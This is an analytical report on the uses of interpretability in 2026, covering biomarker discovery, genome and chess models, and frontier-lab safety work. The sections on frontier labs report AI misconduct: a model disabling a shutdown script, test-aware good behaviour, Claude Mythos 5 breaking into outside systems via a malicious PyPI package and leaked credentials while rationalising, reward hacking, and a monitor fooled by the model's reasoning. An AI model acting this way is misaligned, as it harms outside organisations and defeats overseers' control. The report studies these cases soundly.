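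The gains from better chips and better model designs multiply, so a company with the newest hardware still benefits from a smaller cache. Turning a finding into a saving is often the hard part. For example, Goodfire's study of sparse neuron activity suggests that a model could skip most of its neurons for any one token, but software would have to predict which ones to skip before computing them.

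## Learning new science from the insides of biological models

Goodfire sells interpretability as a way to design and debug models, and also to find out what scientific models have learned that people don't know yet. A model trained on DNA from patients' blood may detect a disease without its developers knowing how. If they could find out, they might build a simpler test or learn something about the disease. In *Life Sciences*, Goodfire promises findings that a model's outputs alone would not reveal.

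The main example so far is a study of Alzheimer's disease that Goodfire and Prima Mente published in January 2026.

### How Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Some of the DNA letters carry methyl groups, chemical marks that help control which genes a cell uses. The length of the pieces is also informative. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and after the cell dies, enzymes tend to cut the DNA between the spools. A typical piece is therefore about 167 letters long, enough to go around one spool with a little left over.

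Prima Mente trained its model, Pleiades, which has 7 billion weights, on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a DNA letter or a methyl group. The company then trained a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the data came from an Oxford University study of 81 people, about half with the disease. Their blood samples yielded more than 30 billion DNA fragments. The classifier used only those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types.

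The researchers first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately predicted a fragment's methylation and length, but were less accurate for its position in the genome. The probes showed what information the classifier could use, but not what it did use. To find that out, the researchers trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

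SAEs are supposed to be good at this kind of job, since nobody had told the researchers to look for length. But their probes had already found length in the activations, so they might have reached the same conclusion without an SAE by deleting the length direction, then the methylation direction, and comparing the damage.

### The test on new patients

To check the finding, the researchers built a much simpler classifier that doesn't use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions, for a total of 2,478 candidate measures. They then selected measures on each of 100 random resamples of the patients and kept the 11 that were selected at least 90 times. They combined these into a score using logistic regression, which uses the same formula as a linear probe.

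They then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA, who differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, they put two kinds of marker from earlier research through the same procedure. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

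| Measures used | AUROC on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three markers, but the intervals overlap a lot. Suppose 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's. That would give 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 13/156, or 0.08. A few unusual patients could therefore account for much of the difference between the markers.

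The classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier detects Alzheimer's specifically, not brain disease in general, which would be useful to doctors. The score could also mean that the classifier doesn't transfer well to new datasets.

Doctors can already test blood for proteins associated with Alzheimer's, such as p-tau217, but Goodfire didn't compare its classifier with a protein test on the same people. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that the full Pleiades model detected early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success, or 97% when combined with protein markers. *FINGERS-7B* describes another model that scored 0.92 at detecting Alzheimer's before symptoms appear, about as well as the leading protein markers. These results come from different patients, so they are only a rough guide. Fragment length alone probably wouldn't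 replace a protein test, but it might be a useful addition to one.

Goodfire called the work an early proof of concept and said that validation in larger cohorts was under way. About a week later, when announcing its February funding, it described the result as "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). A test on 25 people is too small to support that claim. Prima Mente is also using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, according to GEN, though the study will reveal more about the full model than about the simple classifier.

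### Whether ordinary statistics would have found the same markers

The final classifier is ordinary statistics. Researchers used interpretability to choose what to measure, a role Goodfire similarly calls "hypothesis triage". How much interpretability helped depends on how likely researchers were to try fragment length without it.

Researchers would quite likely have looked at DNA fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's without Goodfire's work. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on DNA fragments, traces the idea of using fragment length to a 2012 patent on the shorter fragments found in cancer patients. It also cites a small 2020 study by Santamaria and colleagues, which found that Alzheimer's patients had less DNA at the usual lengths of about 166 and 500 letters. Goodfire seems to have missed this study, since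 it wrote that existing research had not tied Alzheimer's to fragment length.

Researchers have found similar patterns without examining a model's internals. Heuer, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentation signatures for disease state prediction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, used regression on 192 blood samples from two cohorts. In both cohorts, patients with ALS, another disease that kills nerve cells, had shorter DNA fragments on average. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* reports a study of 1,446 people that calculated fragment patterns directly from low-coverage sequencing. The study detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 people, about six times the size of Goodfire's two cohorts combined.

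Comparing only overall fragment length might have missed the signal, however. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 letters, a difference that was not statistically significant. Goodfire's classifier instead ranks each person's regions against one another, so if all of one patient's fragments were five letters shorter, the regions' ranks for average length would stay the same. An analyst would have had to look region by region to find the signal, but the researchers analyzed methylation that way, and adding seven measures of length to the same procedure would have taken little extra work.

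However researchers arrive at fragment length, they have to rule out false leads. With 2,478 candidates and only 81 people, some measures will separate the two groups by chance, and resampling the same people gives only limited protection against this. Liu and colleagues note that the type of blood tube and the delay before processing can also change fragment lengths, and that the share of short fragments rises within 30 minutes of a meal. Goodfire's ranking should remove some of these effects, and testing on a second cohort helps, but neither can show that the disease itself causes the pattern.

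General-purpose AI is also making it easier to try every plausible measure. In August 2026, Ai2 reported that its AutoDiscovery system had helped cancer researchers find and validate an immune signal in a type of breast cancer. The following month, Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents had searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). Nobody knows yet what the system does. If agents can test hundreds of known measures overnight, choosing which to test first is less useful, and interpretability is most valuable for patterns that, unlike fragment length, no biologist would have put on the list.

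### Evo 2 and the Mayo Clinic

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, learned from 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. Researchers who examined its internals mostly found biology they already knew. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports features for exon–intron boundaries, where the parts of a gene that a cell keeps meet the parts it cuts out. Goodfire, which worked with Arc on the analysis, says features can also represent concepts such as alpha helices, a common shape in proteins. Goodfire later found that the model arranges species in a pattern resembling the tree of life.

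These matches are good evidence that the tools work, because Evo 2 learned from raw DNA. The model could also have learned things biologists haven't discovered. Researchers name a feature by comparing it with existing maps of the genome, and a feature for something undiscovered would match none of them.

Goodfire's work with the Mayo Clinic uses what Evo 2 has learned to predict which genetic variants cause disease, rather than to learn new science from the model. ClinVar, a public database, lists 4.2 million variants, which are points where people's genomes differ. Nobody knows whether about 2 million of them are harmful. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* (2026) describes a probe that compares Evo 2's activations on the normal and altered sequences and estimates whether the change causes disease. The probe scored an AUROC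 of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants, better than existing tools. (*EVEE*, the technical paper, puts the number at 833,000.) It also scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although its training data included none.

An overall score like this can overstate how well a method works, since some kinds of variant are nearly always harmful and others nearly always harmless. A Goodfire researcher later tried a similar probe on a protein model, using only changes to a single amino acid, in proteins unlike any in the training data. It scored 0.948 AUROC on 12,565 such variants, according to ching-goodfire's *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*. The two probes read different models, so the difference between their scores can't be attributed to the harder test alone.

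To explain a prediction, Goodfire uses more probes for known elements, such as the places where a cell cuts and rejoins a gene's message, and measures how much the variant changes each probe's output. A language model turns the results into a written explanation. An LLM judge gave these explanations 3.8 out of 5 on 154 well-understood variants, compared with 2.8 when the language model had only basic facts about the variant. Goodfire says the explanations are hypotheses that still need to be tested in experiments, and the probes can't find unknown mechanisms. It has put the predictions for all 4.2 million variants online for free.

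The Mayo Clinic project has much stronger evidence than the Alzheimer's study, with hundreds of thousands of test cases instead of 25. Its benefit comes from a probe that reads a capable model's activations, as with Google's and Anthropic's monitors. The project is also less ambitious, since a hospital could use the probe's score without learning any new biology.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

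The best demonstration that people can learn something new from a model's internals comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that it had developed many of the concepts human players use, though it had never seen a human game. McGrath later co-founded Goodfire.

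Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it had considered and rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples and the concept fit AlphaZero's own games better than human ones.

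Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, and their scores rose by between 6 and 42 percentage points. These gains amount to only a few puzzles, since 6 points is one extra puzzle out of 16 and 42 points is five out of 12. Schut and colleagues, who published the study in a journal in 2025, call it preliminary and a proof of concept.

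The study also had no comparison group. Grandmasters already learn a lot by studying the moves of chess programs, which is a black-box method. To show that using AlphaZero's internals helped, the researchers would have needed to teach other grandmasters with puzzles chosen in a simpler way, such as positions where AlphaZero's move surprises strong players.

The study goes further than the work on Evo 2 because it deliberately looked for concepts without human names. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) suggests where such concepts might be. In another chess model, also of grandmaster strength, the early layers represented human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers with only 50–65%. Probes for known concepts would find little in the deeper layers, even if those layers contain much of what makes the model strong.

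Chess is an unusually easy subject for this kind of research. AlphaZero can supply a good move for any position, so researchers can find out within hours whether a player has learned something. Alzheimer's research is slower because researchers have to recruit patients and wait for results.

### A source of income outside general-purpose AI

Even uncertain interpretability findings can be worth paying for if they help a biotechnology company choose which biomarkers to test. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time, and it needed to narrow down the list before it could seek regulatory approval. Suppose it costs $1 million to test a candidate properly and one in ten succeeds, so each success costs $10 million on average. If analyzing the model raised the success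 rate to one in five, each success would cost $5 million, and the analysis could be worth up to $5 million per success. Nobody has measured such an improvement yet, and a fair test would compare the analysis with what a good statistician or an AI agent could do with the same data.

The service also takes a lot of expert labour. Goodfire's researchers joined Prima Mente's team for the project, and each new model needs much of the same work again. The Mayo Clinic, another partner, also has a financial interest in the technology, which Goodfire disclosed when it announced their collaboration.

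People who worry about the pace of AI development have a reason to prefer this income to money from selling better post-training or faster inference. A biomarker such as fragment length in Alzheimer's is valuable for what it reveals about the disease, and finding it doesn't make chatbots more capable. Hospitals and drug companies could pay for researchers, computing power and better tools, some of which would also help people study language models.

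The tools can also carry over to commercial uses. Goodfire sells scientific discovery and intentional design on the same platform, so an improvement that a drug company pays for may soon help a customer who trains language models. But biology customers may also fund research that does little for AI safety. If a hospital needs only a probe on Evo 2, its money will go into better probes and more patient data, and little will go into working out how a language model reasons.

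## What frontier laboratories use interpretability for

The companies that build the most capable models can test interpretability more thoroughly than anyone else, because they have the weights, the training data and the computing power. Google and Anthropic already use probes to screen for misuse. In most of the other projects that they and OpenAI have described, researchers try to find out why a model misbehaved, or whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well outside them.

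### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, chooses a task on present-day models that can stand in for that problem, which it calls a proxy task, and judges methods by their results on the task. For example, to study whether researchers can uncover a model's secret goals, one group can train a goal into a model and another can try to find it.

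The team had concluded that researchers were still far from a near-complete understanding of a model, but that even a very incomplete one had already proved useful. AI had also advanced so quickly that safety problems researchers had once only imagined were now appearing in models they could study.

The team's work on SAEs had also made it wary of measuring progress without a task. For much of 2024, the researchers tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. They succeeded, but they didn't know how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, or what reducing it further would let them do. They learned more from testing SAEs on specific tasks such as detecting harmful intent, where a simple probe outperformed them.

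Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve the model's internals. The team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. They gave the model a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When they added that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they stopped there without using any white-box method.

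When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used interpretability to find a direction in the model's activations for this awareness. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

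A prompt telling the model that it was not being tested might not have worked as well, since a model that suspects a test has little reason to believe such a denial. The 8% is only an estimate, because steering removed the awareness only partly and can have side effects. Nanda (2025) stressed in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering had worked better in this case than more complex methods. SAEs, which researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did not outperform simple steering.

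One reader of the announcement objected that this approach steers people away from important science. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But it thinks too many already do, because researchers enjoy such work most.

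The history of attention sinks gives some support to both sides, because researchers found the pattern out of curiosity years before it became useful for a practical problem.

### Anthropic's new priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would focus on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its root causes. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, good behaviour in familiar tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, and developers need other evidence.

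The two companies' teams now have similar aims but work differently. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team starts with an interesting question or an odd behaviour, explores it freely with whatever tools are available, and uses measurable tasks mainly to check its conclusions at the end. Google DeepMind advises most researchers to be stricter, and tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working.

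### OpenAI's persona feature

In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched for the cause of emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in single subjects such as health or car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare the model's activations before and after this training, looking for features that had grown stronger.

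One of these features responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model give misaligned answers, and turning it down in a misaligned model improved the answers. This suggests that training on bad advice had strengthened a character the model had already learned from earlier training text, rather than teaching it many separate kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic's persona vectors rely on a similar idea.

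The model's outputs alone would have shown that it was misaligned, but not that one feature had so much influence over it. However, some reasoning models with the same problem wrote about playing a "bad boy" persona, so a careful reader might have guessed at the explanation. The feature was more useful as an early warning, because in some experiments it became more active before the researchers' standard test detected misalignment.

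Ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored the model's behaviour, even when those examples came from a different subject from the bad ones. A developer could have done this with very little effort and without knowing about the persona feature. Wang and colleagues had corrupted the models on purpose for the experiment, so the fine-tuning did not repair a product.

### Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests

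In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth in August. In each test, the model's task was to find a secret piece of text in a fictional company's systems. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

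In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, after spending hundreds of steps finding an email address and phone number it could use to register. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

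In July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its September assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing their task.

Most of the evidence for this change of view came from black-box tests. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the pieces. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system but interpreted the same evidence differently once it was committed to a plan.

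The researchers also changed the text at points in the incident and let the model continue from there. Adding stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model settled on the PyPI plan raised the share of its reasoning that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time with or without this change. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

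A reminder about which systems were in scope also worked, but it quickly lost its effect.

| Steps between the reminder and the next action | Share of runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This suggests that a practical remedy is to repeat the limits of a task as the model works. It also suggests that the model's own recent activity strongly influenced what it did next. The researchers found the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth.

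### What the activations added

The researchers used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. The first, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes just before a given word in ordinary text. If an activation looks like those that usually precede "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even if it writes something else. The second, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, describes activations in English.

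The template lens registered words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in similar control text. The difference is small. If the control text is a fair comparison, about 70% of those signals would have appeared anyway.

The autoencoders gave a clearer hint. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the descriptions of its activations indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text didn't. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the description indicated that a real one had loaded. But "real" could mean that the page belonged to an actual payment company, or only that it had loaded properly and looked like a normal payment page.

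The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether it was doing any harm and examined its activations as it answered. When it replied that everything was simulated and harmless, the descriptions of its activations consistently mentioned rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text.

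For comparison, an unreleased research model involved in another of the incidents often said that it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on with its task. The tool's descriptions consistently mentioned rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This makes it less likely that the tool produces such descriptions at random, but it doesn't rule out the innocent explanation, because an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing.

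Anthropic calls the evidence from Mythos 5's activations only weakly suggestive, and inconclusive on its own. It also trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than interpretability results, because researchers have more experience with that kind of evidence. The activations therefore supported a conclusion the researchers could already draw from black-box tests. The activations also raised the possibility that Mythos 5 had doubts it never expressed, which those tests couldn't show directly.

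The incident is also a good reason to keep developing such tools. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harming nobody. A monitor that reads activations might be less easily misled, and it would only need to raise one alarm in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Whether it would be practical depends on how often the same signals appear when a model has done nothing wrong.

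Anthropic runs cyber classifiers, a simpler safeguard, on Claude Fable 5, and says they would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers probably include a probe, so interpretability might have been more useful for preventing the break-ins than for explaining them. Anthropic had switched such safeguards off for the tests, as is usual when evaluators want to measure a model's full abilities.

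### What changed in Anthropic's training

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training data and in production models going back to the Claude 4 series, but found no single root cause. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

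Anthropic has changed its training in several ways this year, mostly in response to what models wrote and did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February. During reinforcement learning, Claude Mythos Preview began to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks, and resumed from a version of the model that hadn't yet learned these habits.

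In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including some that a model could cheat on, and Anthropic reinstated the flagged tasks only after fixing them. To test whether such tasks cause wider misbehaviour, its researchers later trained a model on 80 tasks known to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree.

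This strong evidence about a root cause came from changing the training data and observing the result. An SAE or a natural language autoencoder can suggest what a model is representing, but developers still have to find out which part of training produced that representation. Anthropic's autoencoders helped it find the source of a simpler fault, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language. Biased reasoning could have many sources, which would make it much harder to trace. METR, an independent evaluator, is also investigating the incidents, so a fuller explanation may follow.

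### Goodfire researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to embed researchers from Goodfire in the company to help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire has promoted this use of interpretability most strongly, and OpenAI can try it on much larger models than those in Goodfire's published experiments. The agreement suggests that OpenAI sees some value in outside specialists even though it has its own interpretability researchers.

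There are no results yet. The most convincing would be faults that OpenAI's usual tests had missed, or training runs that it stopped early because the activations showed signs of a problem. Even then, OpenAI would need to compare the resources this takes with those needed to read more of the model's output, which is how Anthropic caught the problem with Mythos Preview after only three days.

### Automated fixes for ten alignment failures

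Interpretability also has to compete with AI systems that can try many fixes quickly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found ways to reduce all ten alignment failures it was given. Five copies worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the score before trying again. They weren't allowed to train on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model.

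For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed 50% of the gap. The researchers combine several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%. The table gives the best result for each failure.

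| Failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

The best methods also helped on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team rejected any method that significantly lowered scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips.

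Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favors the AI because the researchers submitted their ideas without testing them, while the AI could improve its own over roughly 150 attempts.

### Whether the automated fixes used model internals

The AI researchers proposed 1,601 methods, 24% of which steered or edited activations. They often defended against jailbreaks by combining safety training with changes to the model's refusal direction. The best method for sycophancy steered a copy of the model's activations away from a sycophantic direction, then trained the original model to imitate the steered copy.

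Chen and colleagues tested how much each ingredient mattered for sycophancy by limiting what the AI researchers could use.

| Methods allowed | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning on public data only | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any permitted data, plus imitating a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

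Most of the improvement came from having the model imitate an unsteered copy of itself. Steering and the other methods added at most 7.7 points. That gain could be partly due to chance, because each result comes from a single search. In another experiment on sycophancy with the same model, the researchers were trying to measure differences of a similar size, and found that results varied by more than that between repeated searches.

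The best fix for deception trained the model on pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read. This method didn't read or alter activations, so a count of white-box methods would leave it out, but interpretability did influence its design. Citing earlier evidence that models store facts mainly in the feed-forward parts of the network, the AI researcher changed only the attention parts in the hope of leaving the model's knowledge intact.

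In a further experiment, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The rules let it create training data but not new training methods, so it couldn't use steering. The search also optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so 65% may slightly overstate the improvement.

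Success in a search like this doesn't always carry over to a real product. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 beat a human team but the gains vanished in production.

The automated method also needs a test that measures the failure. When the AI researchers had only one benchmark for prompt injection, they closed 71% of the gap on it, but on two other benchmarks for the same failure they closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main obstacles to automating this work, and tools such as SAEs are most useful for finding these failures. Once such a tool has found a fault and someone has written a test for it, an automated search may well fix it with less effort.

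### Gains in general capability

In these projects, researchers used interpretability to correct a misleading test, explain bad behaviour or look for hidden doubts. None of the projects aimed to make a model more capable, and the automated fixes only had to avoid making the models worse at other tasks. OpenAI's work with Goodfire could become an exception if it makes training more efficient.

Laboratories may also be keeping such gains secret. Publishing a safety investigation improves a company's reputation and reveals little that competitors can use, whereas explaining how it got a better model from the same computing power would help them. Amodei has said that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. Published work therefore probably makes the field look more concerned with safety, and less useful for building stronger models, than it is.

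## Whether the benefits favour cautious developers

If laboratories are keeping some gains from interpretability secret, those gains could affect which of them leads. A developer that puts effort into safety has less left for improving capabilities, so it risks falling behind less careful rivals. But if understanding a model also helps improve it, a developer could be careful and still keep up. Amodei hopes Anthropic will gain roughly this kind of commercial advantage. McGrath makes a bolder prediction in Goodfire's essay on intentional design: developers will get a dramatically better return on added computing power.

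The argument that interpretability research favours cautious developers holds only if the gain is large enough to offset the disadvantages of caution and arrives before the race is decided. The gain must also be hard to copy. Copying is the biggest problem for the argument, because a careless rival with the same methods would get the gain without being cautious.

### How easily rivals can copy the methods

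Researchers publish most interpretability methods, and competitors write some of the papers together. Staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which lists what the field has yet to solve. Google DeepMind has also publicly released its Gemma Scope SAEs.

Useful findings spread quickly. Potts credits the study of attention sinks and outlier activations with fundamental improvements, but the whole field benefited from them, and several companies adopted StreamingLLM within months.

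A company without its own experts can buy the methods. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, business customers pay $1,000 a month per user for Goodfire's platform, Silico, so a team of ten would pay $120,000 a year. A custom project with Goodfire's engineers can cost more than $1 million. Silico includes much of what a newcomer would otherwise have to learn, such as how to manage a cluster of chips and check an experiment. Goodfire plans discounts and grants for safety research, but a discount on $120,000 hardly matters to a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model.

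### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

A developer could buy a supplier to stop it from serving rivals. In 2026, OpenAI discussed paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, at least four times its February valuation. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. Over the summer, OpenAI's staff had been investigating how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The talks reportedly failed partly because Goodfire's executives preferred to stay independent and sell to many developers. Goodfire researchers are working inside OpenAI instead.

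The price is poor evidence that interpretability makes models more capable, because OpenAI never paid it and the company's immediate problem was misbehaviour. The outcome is more informative. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire has helped build a supplier that now works for one of Anthropic's main rivals. That is good news for anyone who wants every developer to understand its models, but it weakens the hope that interpretability will put one careful developer ahead.

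Selling the methods wouldn't necessarily have been better for caution either, because the highest bidder might not have been the most careful developer.

### What a developer can keep to itself

Skilled staff are harder to copy than papers. Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Anyone can read Cammarata's long essay on neurons for free, so OpenAI presumably wanted the ability to apply and extend it. But people change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Cammarata used to work at OpenAI, and in Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* an investor says the start-up's whole team came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

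Infrastructure is less of a barrier for leading developers. Few universities could afford to train SAEs on the scale of Gemma Scope 2, but Google's main competitors could.

Access to its own models protects a laboratory's advantage more, because outsiders don't have the weights and probes don't carry over to other models. Much of what a developer learns is also about its own training data, such as which preference pairs weaken refusals, and is of little use to a rival. However, the rival can run the same procedure on its own model and data. The developer that went first keeps its results and experience, but its head start lasts only until the rival catches up.

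### When caution pays

A simple model shows how long that head start has to be. Suppose two developers begin level, and each would normally make one month's progress every month. The cautious developer spends a share s of its effort on safety, which slows it by that share. It also uses interpretability, which makes the rest of its effort more productive by a share g. The rival spends nothing on safety and copies the method after d months. After T months, their progress is

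cautious developer = (1 + g) × (1 − s) × T

rival = d + (1 + g) × (T − d)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the cautious developer's lead:

lead = g × d − s × (1 + g) × T

The head start, g × d, stops growing once the rival has copied the method, but the progress lost to caution adds up for as long as the race lasts. The table shows the cautious developer's lead after a year, in months of progress, if it spends 10% of its effort on safety. Without interpretability, that developer would be 1.2 months behind.

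| Gain from interpretability | Copied after 3 months | Copied after 6 months | Not copied within the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| 20% | −0.8 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| 50% | −0.3 | +1.2 | +4.2 |

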